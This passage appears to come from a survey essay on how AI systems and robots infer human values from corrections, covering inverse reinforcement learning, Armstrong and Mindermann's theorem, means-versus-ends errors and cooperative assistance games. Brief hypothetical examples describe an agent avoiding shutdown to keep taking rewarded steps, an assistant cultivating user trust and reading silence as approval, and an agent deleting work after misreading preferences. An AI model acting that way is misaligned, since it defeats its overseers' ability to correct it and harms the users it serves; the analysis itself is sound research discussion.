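During training, Wang and Fitzgerald gave their models the true goals and adjusted each value function until its probabilities were concentrated around the hole where the shape belonged. In testing, they kept the value function fixed and inferred the goal. Unlike the robot in the garage, these models never had to infer what people want and how they correct at the same time, because the goals were already known while the models learned how people correct.

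The researchers knew the goals because they had assigned them. They had also defined a goal as a position on a board. The model had about 2,500 candidate positions, spaced one centimetre apart on a fixed 40 by 60 cm grid, and its features described how the arm was moving in relation to each one. A participant who intervened because the arm was noisy, or because she wanted the blocks sorted by size, could not have conveyed that to the model. It would have selected the position that best explained what she did. Any robot will do the same unless it also checks whether any of its hypotheses explain the correction.

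Bajcsy and colleagues took the opposite approach to avoiding the circle. They wrote the human model by hand, including the assumption that a push is an improvement, and left the robot to infer one unknown weight. This is useful because users differ in how much they care about something like mug height, but the designer still has to know that it matters. In both systems, the designers supplied the human model, so premise 3 of the circularity argument holds, but premise 6, that they cannot specify what people want, does not hold for tasks this small.

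*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system in which a language model does part of the designers' work. A person types a correction, such as a request not to spill coffee on a laptop. The language model adds a feature for distance from the laptop, broadens it to cover other electronics, and removes features that seem irrelevant. It also writes the code that measures each new feature, and the robot then learns the features' weights from demonstrations. Twelve people who tried FLEX rated it better at understanding their intentions than two simpler methods, though here too the researchers had chosen the preferences in advance.

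FLEX can therefore learn about things that its designers never listed. It adds them based on the language model's predictions of what people usually care about. The paper reports that this works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. Users with these unusual preferences are the ones who most need their corrections to work. For example, if someone wants her coffee right beside her laptop, the robot may keep moving it away.

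## Can watching people settle how their corrections should be read?

Researchers could train these robots because they had assigned the participants' goals or had written down beforehand how people make corrections. A designer who can do neither can't make up for it with more data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that the agent can't work out both what its owner wants and how she goes about getting it just by watching her, however long it watches. The tie between the reliable and the contrary owner in the garage is a small case of their result.

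### Any wants fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. Her reward function R scores every action in every situation, from −1 to 1. Her planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, so her skill, laziness, biases and confusions all belong to the planner. Her behaviour π is the complete list of what she would do in each situation, including when she would press stop. A planner and a reward function are a compatible pair if together they produce exactly that behaviour:

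p(R) = π

A human model, in these terms, is the agent's guess at p.

They then assume that the agent knows how the world works and already knows π in full, so it could predict everything she does and would learn nothing from watching longer. Even so, for any behaviour π and any reward function R, some planner makes the two compatible. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives; then p(R) = π.

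A robot could suppose that its owner wants every box in the garage burnt, and that what she wants has no effect on what she does. This fits every button press she has made or ever will make. Nobody is like that, but the robot can't learn this from watching her. It needs a prior assumption about how people's actions relate to what they want.

Inverse reinforcement learning has an older ambiguity that does much less damage. Even an agent that knows the planner exactly can recover rewards only up to what researchers call shaping, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains. Someone could add a bonus for entering a state and take it back on leaving, and the person's behaviour would stay the same:

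R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · (expected h of the next state) − h(s)

Here h is any function of the state and γ is the discount on future rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how economists face the same gap when they estimate preferences from choices. The same behaviour is best under all these reward functions in the environment where the agent learned them, so the agent can safely use any of them there. Under Armstrong and Mindermann's candidates, however, opposite behaviours can be best. Watching a person in many more environments can narrow down their rewards if they plan perfectly, but it may not help choose between these candidates.

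They measure the possible harm by regret, which is the difference between the best result the agent could have achieved and the one it did achieve, judged by the person's true reward function. Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved that whatever the agent does, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half the worst possible. For any reward function R, the agent's regret under R and its regret under −R add up to the gap between the best and worst results under R, so at least one of them is half the gap or more. In the garage, suppose the right decision about a box is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, a gap of 2. A robot that keeps the box has a regret of 0 if its owner wants it kept and 2 if she doesn't. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 either way, and no policy can guarantee less.

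### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

Scientists also have endless theories that fit their data, and they prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that the same preference wouldn't lead an agent to reject a planner that ignores its input, even though such a planner looks contrived. They measure simplicity by program length, as Yudkowsky does, and they describe three "degenerate" pairs that are about as simple as any explanation of a person's behaviour can be.

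| Planner | Reward function | What an agent would do if it adopted that reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: does what she does, whatever she wants | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate score | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Keep her doing exactly what she does now, mistakes included |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate score | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Get her to do anything else |

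A short program can generate her behaviour from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward function, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each degenerate pair consists of the behaviour plus a few lines of code, so it can't be much more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

An agent could rule out these three by name, but a more troubling pair would remain. Negating both parts of the pair a sensible observer would choose gives a person who wants the reverse of everything she seems to want, and who plans to get as little of what she wants as possible. Her behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer, but an agent that served this reward function would work against her.

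Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't help, since the indifferent pair takes about as long to run as the behaviour does. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered requiring the planner and the reward function to be similarly complex. This requirement excludes the three pairs in the table, but it should still allow mixtures, such as a planner that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest.

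The claim that any reward function fits and the bound on regret are both theorems, but the claims about simplicity are theorems only for certain programming languages. One could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single character 0 and every other pair takes pages. Program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their proofs to "reasonable" languages, which can briefly express a few operations such as applying a planner or negating a pair. They leave it to intuition how short those expressions must be.

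Their final step is a conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that a sensible pair has to contain exact information about a person's biases. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. The sensible pair would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to favour one explanation where observers disagree. Americans and Indians, for instance, explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

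This argument has a gap. If people's wants and planning habits produce their behaviour, a sensible pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate it. The degenerate pairs would then be longer, because they would have to contain the sensible pair plus a few lines. But even if the conjecture is false, the negated pair remains a problem. If the agent halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program, and the two minus signs add ten bits, the negated pair is about a thousand times less likely. But in a programming language with a built-in command for minimising and none for maximising, the negated pair could be the shorter one. It would be rash to let an agent's idea of what people want depend on the choice of programming language.

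One objection is that the same argument applies to physics. Any history of the universe fits an empty beginning plus a law that lists every later event, yet physicists do well by preferring simple laws. But a physicist who only wants to predict events can use any theory that predicts them correctly. An agent that wants to help someone also has to decide which part of its explanation of her behavior describes the values it should serve.

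### Hume's gap and what can bridge it

Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as an instance of David Hume's observation that no set of facts about how things are implies how they ought to be. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) makes the same connection. Someone may pick one option over another because of a deep commitment, a whim, social pressure or a misunderstanding, and the record of the choice is the same in each case.

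If wants are psychological facts, as de Font-Reaulx takes them to be, then inferring them from behaviour means inferring one fact from another, so the analogy with Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" is loose. The gap matters more when somebody has to decide which of a person's habits are mistakes. For example, people typically prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days some of them take $100 immediately rather than wait a day for $110. An observer can call this a planning bias or say that they now want something different. Which choice an agent should respect is partly a question of what ought to happen.

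Armstrong and Mindermann call what is missing a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what people want, or how they fall short of it, that can't be learned from observing behaviour. People constantly judge one another's wants and lapses and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few simple ones would be enough and that data could fill in the rest.

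Evidence from inside a person's head could supplement evidence from their behaviour. In the paper's example, Alice holds a strong poker hand, Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be judging by the cards, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be judging by his manner, which suggests that he has the one hand that beats hers. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both fit the call. Anyone who could read her algorithm could tell them apart, because she calls when she estimates her chance of winning at above a half in the first case and below a half in the second. But the reader would have to know which part of the algorithm represents the chance of winning, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain.

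### Cases where the wish is already known

A cheaper way to break the tie is to start with cases where the designers already know what the person wants. Suppose the garage robot handles 20 boxes whose owner's wishes its designers know, perhaps because they asked her. In 18 cases, she uses the stop button as the reliable model predicts, and in the other two she does the opposite. The reliable model gives each of the 18 a probability of 0.9 and each of the two a probability of 0.1. The contrary model reverses these figures. The evidence therefore favours the reliable model by

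(0.9¹⁸ × 0.1²) / (0.1¹⁸ × 0.9²) = 9¹⁶

which is nearly two thousand million million to one. When the owner then presses stop over a box whose fate she hasn't discussed, the robot can be 90% sure that she wants to keep it. A thousand presses couldn't achieve that when the robot knew none of her wishes.

The calculation assumes that she uses the button in the same way for known and unknown boxes. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 20% chance that she doesn't, in which case she is equally likely to be reliable or contrary about the unknown ones. It is then 90% confident that she is reliable about them, and one press makes it only 82% sure that she wants to keep the box. Further presses over the same box can't raise this above 90%. Adding more known boxes doesn't help, because the doubt is about whether they resemble the unknown ones. They may well differ, because designers can most easily establish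 people's wishes in simple, familiar cases, while the agent most needs corrections in strange ones.

Cases where the person's wish is known also depend on a normative assumption, since someone has to decide that it is known. Sometimes this is easy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a tennis player serving, who gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. An economist who assumes this reward can use the player's choices to estimate what the player believes. Few human activities have such an agreed purpose.

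### Learning people's biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn the planner instead of assuming one. Their example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. An agent that wrongly concluded that the student enjoys writing late at night might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

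Twelve simulated demonstrators moved around small grids with rewarding and punishing squares. There were six types, each with a noisy version. One type planned perfectly, and the others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to grab nearby rewards. The agent modelled a demonstrator's planning with a neural network that had a planning procedure built in, and it assumed that the demonstrator planned the same way on every grid. One version of the agent saw 7,000 grids with the rewards revealed, learned from them how the demonstrator planned, and then inferred the rewards on 1,000 more. A second version never saw the true rewards. It started with a model trained to plan optimally, then adjusted the model and its reward estimates together. A third version did the same but started with a random model.

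The researchers then made perfect plans using the inferred rewards and measured how much of the available true reward those plans earned. They also tested how well each version predicted the demonstrator's moves on new grids.

| What the agent had to go on | True reward earned (average of 12 demonstrators) | Moves predicted (perfect demonstrator) |
|---|---|---|
| Known rewards on 7,000 grids | 89.5% | 62.0% |
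| A start from near-optimal planning | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| A fixed assumption of noisy choice | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| A fixed assumption of perfect planning | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| No anchor | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The bottom row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in practice. With no anchor, the agent predicted each of the twelve demonstrators' moves better than any other version did, but it learned almost nothing about what they wanted. A designer who chose a version by its predictions would have picked the one that was worst at learning the demonstrators' values.

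Shah and colleagues nevertheless had reservations about learning biases. For the perfect demonstrator, an exact planning algorithm used in place of the network earned 98.1%, while the version with known rewards earned 86.9%, and they concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning. Their full results are more favorable to learning. The exact planner earned at least 87% with each of the six noise-free demonstrators but less than 10% with two of the noisy ones, and averaged 71.9%. However, all the demonstrators were programs, and Shah and colleagues caution that real people may have different biases in different tasks.

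The network's inaccuracy was avoidable. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) dropped the planner and trained a model to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples where they knew both. On Shah and colleagues' grids, it came close to the maximum with every type of demonstrator. It also worked in a simulated task where a robot arm had to pick up an object and place it, even though the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching towards the goal without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress.

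Schwarzer and colleagues proved that with enough data their method gets as close to the true rewards as the behaviour allows, provided that the behaviour it is used on comes from the same distribution as the behaviour it was trained on. This generalizes the assumption about the owner's button. The method also needs many cases where the true reward is known. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their true reward. In a test with deliberately misleading demonstrations, cutting this to 80 tasks and 100 labels per task reduced progress on the pick-and-place task to 2%. Simulators can supply millions of such labels, but nobody has a comparable set of situations labelled with what a person truly wanted.

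A language model might supply the judgement instead. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on people's comparisons between answers. They used a language model to assess each comparison for likely cognitive biases and adjust β accordingly. They report that the resulting system was more rational even when the comparisons were strongly biased. The normative assumption in this method is that whatever the language model classifies as a bias is one.

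A bias that the agent understands can even make behaviour more informative. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) describe a person near a hole with rewards on either side of it. A rational person walks away whatever the rewards are, so an observer learns nothing about θ. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns which side it is on. The agent can therefore learn from irrational people, provided it knows in what way they are irrational.

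### Changing what happens to the person

An agent might also step in and see how the person reacts. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses between options, learns from the results and may misperceive them, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose an option works 20% of the time, and the user mistakes half of its failures for successes. She will perceive it as working 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 60% of the time, and choose exactly as an unbiased user would if it really worked that often. The paper proves that when a bias is constant like this, no method that uses only her choices can do better than guessing at whether she is biased.

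They then let the observer make an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, but someone with a strong enough confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. Under their model's conditions, the observer can distinguish the two users with any desired reliability after a finite number of failures. The test can miss fixed biases, though. A user who overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success sees forced failures just as an unbiased user would.

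This test doesn't get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which applies even to an agent that knows what the person would do in every situation, including forced failures. The test works because Biechy and colleagues gave the observer only two possible users to choose between and described in advance how each learns. It also requires the observer to make things go wrong for someone on purpose.

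### Does a correction reveal an end or a means?

Even a reliable owner can leave the agent unsure why she is correcting it. She may push a mug that a robot is carrying closer to the table because the mug would break if it fell. That reason doesn't apply to a plastic cup, but a robot that has learned to value low paths for their own sake will carry the cup low anyway.

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) construct a case in which mistaking a means for an end is disastrous. The agent moves between three states: waiting, worth 0 per step; a tiresome chore, worth −1; and a goal, worth, say, 20. The chore leads to the goal, and the goal leads back to a long wait, say 100 steps on average. An agent that keeps going round earns 19 points every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose it has seen people choose the chore and wrongly scores it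 at +1. By its own scores, going round earns 21 points per round, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the chore forever earns 1 per step. So it stays, and the person gets −1 per step, the worst possible result.

They also proved that a common way of learning from choices produces this error. The method assumes that people compare two short stretches of behaviour only by the rewards within each one. If people also consider where each stretch leads, then with unlimited comparisons of single steps the method learns how promising each state is rather than how good it is in itself. They point to an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a program trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. Corrections could cause the same problem. If a person wants an agent to shut down, she will also favour steps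 towards shutting down. An agent that values those steps for their own sake may stay on so that it can keep taking them.

Marklund and colleagues proved the disaster only for their three-state example. They expect similar trouble wherever good outcomes are rare and the steps towards them are easy to repeat, but have left the general theorem to future work. One remedy is to include foresight in the human model, so that the agent expects people's choices to reflect what comes next. Another is shaping, in which the agent loses the bonus for a promising state when it leaves that state, so it gains nothing by going in circles. In theory, the agent would also behave correctly if it learned how good each action is compared with the best one available, but in experiments that Marklund and colleagues cite, agents that had learned this only approximately did badly.

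De Font-Reaulx points out that people hold many of their values for the sake of other values, and that a utility function leaves those connections out. His more ambitious remedy is to have the agent model them and trace a person's choice back to the end it serves. The robot could then see why a plastic cup is different, but it would have to infer the person's beliefs as well as her wants. Methods that estimate both already exist. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites one by Gong and Zhang for people who have mistaken beliefs about how the world works. These methods still need assumptions about how beliefs and wants combine to produce choices.

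### What if there is no single reward function?

All these remedies assume that the person has a reward function for the agent to find. Spizzirri argues that she doesn't, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality, justice and mercy have no common measure, so some conflicts between them have no correct resolution. A reward function gives every outcome a number, so it ranks every pair of outcomes. If Berlin was right, no such function fully represents a person's values, and an agent that is uncertain about which one does is wrong to assume that any does.

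An agent could respond by keeping a separate score for each value and treating one option as better than another only if it scores at least as high on every value and higher on at least one. Spizzirri accepts this as an improvement but points out that the agent still has to act when neither option is better. It must then weight the values, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time, which he thinks is impractical on a large scale.

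People are in the same position, though. Someone torn between honesty and kindness still has to say something, and we still think a friend could learn her values. When neither option is better by her standards, an agent's arbitrary choice may be no worse than hers. The agent would need to ask only when the values conflict and the stakes are high, and nobody has shown how often that would happen. Berlin's view is also contested, and even if it were true, it would matter little for a robot carrying mugs. Spizzirri himself says that a fixed specification is often adequate for limited tools that people supervise.

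He mainly objects to any specification that stops changing while the agent goes on changing the world. He argues that continued correction doesn't solve this, because retraining on new feedback only replaces one fixed target with a more recent one, when the concepts themselves may need revising. His example is an assistant trained to get people's consent, which at first means their explicit approval. Over time its users come to trust it, partly because trusting users are easier to assist, and they approve things they would once have refused. They would presumably also correct it less often, and an agent that took their silence as approval would conclude that it was serving them well.

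## Does treating value learning as a cooperative game break the circle?

Most of the human models so far describe a person who does whatever serves her best at that moment. But someone who knows that a robot is learning from her may act differently, because she also wants it to learn the right lesson. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) accounted for this in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by treating the person and the robot as partners in a game. They point out that making a cup of coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor way to teach it to make coffee. It would be better to explain the steps, show it where the spare coffee is and let it try, even if the first few cups were undrinkable.

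Their game has one person, one robot and fixed goals, which makes it the simplest case of the assistance games that Hadfield-Menell described to Filan.

### The rules

An assistance game has these parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the human and to the robot
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
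- Θ, the possible values of θ
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward, which both players receive
- P₀(s, θ), the prior over starting states and values of θ, which both players know
- γ, a discount on later rewards, between 0 and 1

Play begins with a random draw of a starting state and a θ from P₀. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the score of a pair of policies is the total reward they earn on average:

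J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(s_t, a_H, a_R; θ) ]

This formula includes no separate reward for teaching or learning. The human has a reason to teach, and the robot has a reason to learn, because both will get more reward if the robot knows more about θ.

When two players each hold private information, finding their best pair of policies usually takes too much computation to be practical. In an assistance game, θ is the only private information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to turn the game into a planning problem for a single player. That player is a coordinator who sees everything both players can see, but not θ. Before each step, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and tells the human what to do for each possible θ. It then watches what the human does and updates its belief about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the coordinator can do as well as any pair of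 policies, and that the robot can act optimally using only the current state and its belief about θ, so it doesn't need to remember individual corrections.

With 5 human actions and 10 possible values of θ, the coordinator has 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, instructions to choose from at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that reduces the computation exponentially by using the fact that the human has full information. The method doesn't require her to be perfectly rational. A more basic difficulty is that the approach relies on the human following the coordinator's orders. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program a person to follow a set policy, though they suggest that the solutions might help to train people as teachers.

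### Why an expert makes a poor teacher

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes an expert who acts as if the robot weren't there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting this way isn't always the best way to teach, even when the robot expects it. In their example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She first makes two items, in any combination, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

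Suppose θ is 0.49. An expert acting as if alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth only 1, but the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. For any θ, two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), two paperclips followed by 90 more are worth 92θ, and one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51. Making one of each is best when θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554, whereas an expert acting as if alone would do it only at exactly 0.5.

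They also compared the two kinds of demonstration in simulation, with 500 randomly drawn reward functions on a grid. In one example, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, while the instructive demonstrator visited both good areas. The robot learned more from instructive demonstrations on every measure. It learned best when it assumed a moderate β. A robot that assumes a very low β learns nothing from a path, and one that assumes a very high β expects the same path for many values of θ, so the teacher can't show it which value is hers.

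### From acting alone to teaching

A robot that knows it has a teacher can draw stronger conclusions from what she does. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate this with a robot that has to find out from a person's route whether it may cross some grass. It already knows that the pavement is fine. The reasoning has four steps:

1. A person acting alone who doesn't mind the grass takes either route, half the time each. If she does mind, she keeps to the pavement.
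2. A literal robot assumes that she is acting alone. If it starts at 50% and sees her on the pavement, its belief that the grass is fine falls to (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1), or one third.
3. A pedagogic person anticipates how the literal robot will reason. If she doesn't mind the grass, she always walks on it, because that tells the robot so.
4. A pragmatic robot assumes that she is pedagogic. If it sees her on the pavement, it concludes that the grass is off limits, because otherwise she would have shown it.

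In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), Fisac, Gates and colleagues solved the cooperative game with this kind of reasoning, using cognitive science models of how people make decisions and think about other minds. In the larger games that Malik and colleagues solved, the best human policy also involved teaching, and the robot earned more for the human by interpreting her actions as lessons. But a pragmatic robot has a more elaborate model of the human than a literal one does, and somebody still has to supply that model. The extra reasoning also doesn't guarantee a clear message. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) points out that Fisac and colleagues' method always selects the likeliest action, so the resulting plan may not distinguish between all the hypotheses.

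### A wrong structure that nobody can prevent

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes a small building task in which a literal robot can leave the person no way to get what she wants. Two blocks are already stacked. The person adds a block, and then the robot adds one. She wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correctly placed block scores 1 and each wrong one scores −1.

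Let b be the robot's prior probability that she wants the wide shape. The literal robot assumes that she is acting alone. If she wants the wide shape, she has to put her block at the side. If she wants the tall one, both places are equally good, so the robot expects her to choose each half the time. When she puts her block at the side, its belief in the wide shape becomes

(b × 1) / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

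This limit holds however reliable the robot assumes her to be. The robot will put its own block at the side only if its belief that she wants the wide shape exceeds one half, which requires b to be more than one third. Suppose she wants the wide shape and b is 0.2. She will get the tall shape whether she puts her block at the side or on top. If she puts it at the side, the robot's belief rises only to one third, so it puts its own block on top. If she puts it on top, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and adds the side block.

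A pragmatic robot asks what a teacher would do if she were dealing with that literal robot. Lazarski and Fisac assume that the imagined literal robot occasionally slips and makes the move it thinks worse. With b at 0.2 and the imagined robot's β at 1, the person's two moves have these expected rewards:

| Shape she wants | Her block at the side | Her block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.68 | −0.24 |
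| Tall | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now has a reason to prefer putting her block on top, because doing so makes the imagined robot sure of her goal and so less likely to spoil it. A perfectly reliable teacher will therefore put her block at the side only if she wants the wide shape. When the pragmatic robot sees her do so, it becomes certain that she wants the wide shape, however low b was, and puts its own block at the side too.

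She can teach without making a worse move, since putting the block on top was already one of the best moves for the tall shape. Lazarski and Fisac proved that whenever each goal has its own signals, and those signals are already among the best moves for that goal, one round of such reasoning produces the best possible play for the whole game. They leave for future work the cases where one move is the best signal for several goals.

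The robot's certainty depends on assuming that the teacher is very reliable. With the rewards in the table, if the robot assumes that the person's β is 1, a block at the side brings its belief in the wide shape to only 31%, slightly below the literal robot's limit. With β at 3 it reaches 53%, and with β at 10 it reaches 95%. The pragmatic robot also learns from her choice only because the imagined robot sometimes slips. If the imagined robot never slipped, both moves would earn the same reward whichever shape she wanted.

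### What if she isn't teaching?

Someone who wants the tall shape and gives no thought to the robot will put her block at the side half the time. A pragmatic robot will take this as a request for the wide shape and build it. If 20% of people want the wide shape, the robots build the right structure this often:

| | Pragmatic robot | Literal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person who teaches | 100% | 80% |
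| Person acting alone | 60% | 80% |

The literal robot always ends up with the tall shape, which suits 80% of people. In this example, the pragmatic robot does better overall only if more than half of them are teaching.

Milli and Dragan proved a general version of this. In any game where both players receive the same payoff, a pragmatic robot with a person acting alone does no better than a literal robot with a teacher. The literal robot is by definition the best partner for someone acting alone, so a pragmatic robot can't do better with that person. A teacher does at least as well with the literal robot as someone acting alone would, because otherwise she would have no reason to teach. If designers are going to misjudge whether people teach, it is safer to assume that people don't.

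They then tested both robots on demonstrations by 60 people, who had moved around grids of coloured tiles. Each of the three colours could be safe or dangerous, and the robots had to infer from each person's route which colours were safe. Some people had only played for points. Others knew that another person would learn from their route, and that they would earn a bonus if the learner did well. The literal robot did better even with the people who were trying to teach, although that difference wasn't statistically significant.

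One reason was that only 70% of the would-be teachers fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. In simulations with this mixture of people, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot would still have been ahead, so real people must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan didn't identify. Using a model that better predicted the would-be teachers' moves didn't help the robot. Milli and Dragan proved that a human model can be better at predicting behaviour but worse at inferring what people want, as happened to Shah and colleagues' agent when it had no anchor. They warn against trading the problem of specifying an objective for the "equally, if not more, difficult problem of *human specification*".

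Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control even if its model of humans is inaccurate, because it responds more to what they do. In the block example, each of the person's moves leads the pragmatic robot to build a different structure, while the literal robot builds the tall one whatever she does. She can use this without following the four steps of reasoning. After the robot has misread her once, she may notice that a block at the side makes it build the wide structure.

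This is a good argument for tasks that people repeat, but it doesn't answer Milli and Dragan's objection for tasks where the first mistake does the most harm. Lazarski and Fisac tested their method only on simulated players, so they haven't shown that people learn to steer the robot. They call their robot corrigible because the person can get either structure from any starting belief. Soares and colleagues meant more by the word, and the block example gives the robot no chance to resist correction.

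### Solving larger games

Researchers had previously solved assistance games with fewer than twenty possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an AI assistant build a house together in a version of the video game *Minecraft*, in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the person can see the blueprint. Each correct block placed or removed adds 1 to their shared reward, and each incorrect one subtracts 1.

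The researchers first fixed a model of how the person behaves, which turns the game into a planning problem for the assistant alone. PPO, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error, did badly. Most of the assistant's early guesses about the house were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level, and it separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and the program uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves before choosing a move.

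To choose the human model, they compared several models with recordings of five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of them with a human helper.

| Human model | Error in predicting people's moves | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rational planner | 6.85 | 100% |
| Noisily rational planner | 12.23 | 99% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
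| Real people | – | 80% |

The prediction errors were measured on people building alone. The noisily rational planner, which approximates the noisy chooser that most work on learning from corrections assumes, predicted people's moves worst. Assistants trained with either planner also did worst when paired with the other human models. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore used the combination of imitation and planning.

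With that simulated builder, AssistanceZero built about 26% of each house and cut the builder's own actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to copy the human helper built about 3%. In a second test, 16 people each built a house alone and with three helpers. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the copying assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than on their own. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. In one case it had built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it worked out the right height and removed the others.

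The assistant learned what a broken block means by practising with simulated builders, not from a written rule. The researchers had made these builders from recordings of people whose goals they knew. Wang and Fitzgerald avoided the circle in the same way with their robot arm.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, asked whether a person and an assistant could learn to work together if the assistant had no model of the person. In each of the game's many rounds, the person sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both see the reward. For every action she might take, the assistant runs a separate learning procedure that tries out responses and favours those that have recently earned high rewards. The person follows a more demanding algorithm, which uses all her past preferences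 to plan policies for both players and changes the plan rarely enough for the assistant to keep up.

If both do this, their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP and NP, two classes of computing problem that most experts believe to be different, are the same. Learning may be slow, because the guaranteed limit on the shortfall from this level shrinks with roughly the fourth root of the number of rounds. Making it ten times smaller therefore takes about ten thousand times as many rounds, or about a hundred times as many if the two players agree beforehand on a code in which sequences of her actions stand for policies.

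The assistant can manage without a human model because it sees the true reward after every round. A garage robot would need its owner to tell it after each box how well its decision had suited her, and if she could do that reliably, it would hardly need to interpret her button presses. The guarantee also requires that preferences don't depend on what the players do. If preferences can respond to play in the worst possible way, then with three preferences and two human actions, any pair of learning algorithms can fall short of the best fixed policies by at least a sixth of the maximum reward per round. The guarantee therefore wouldn't cover an assistant that gradually changes what its users want, like the one in Spizzirri's example.

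### Can a convention replace the human model?

The game's definition includes two of the four things that designers supply, the set of possible θ and the prior. Designers still have to get these from somewhere, and now the person has to know the prior too. The game handles the aim better, because both players share the human's reward and so the robot pursues whatever she wants. Training an agent to do that is harder. Laidlaw and colleagues could score their assistant against blueprints stored in the simulator, but there is no equivalent record of human values to score an agent against.

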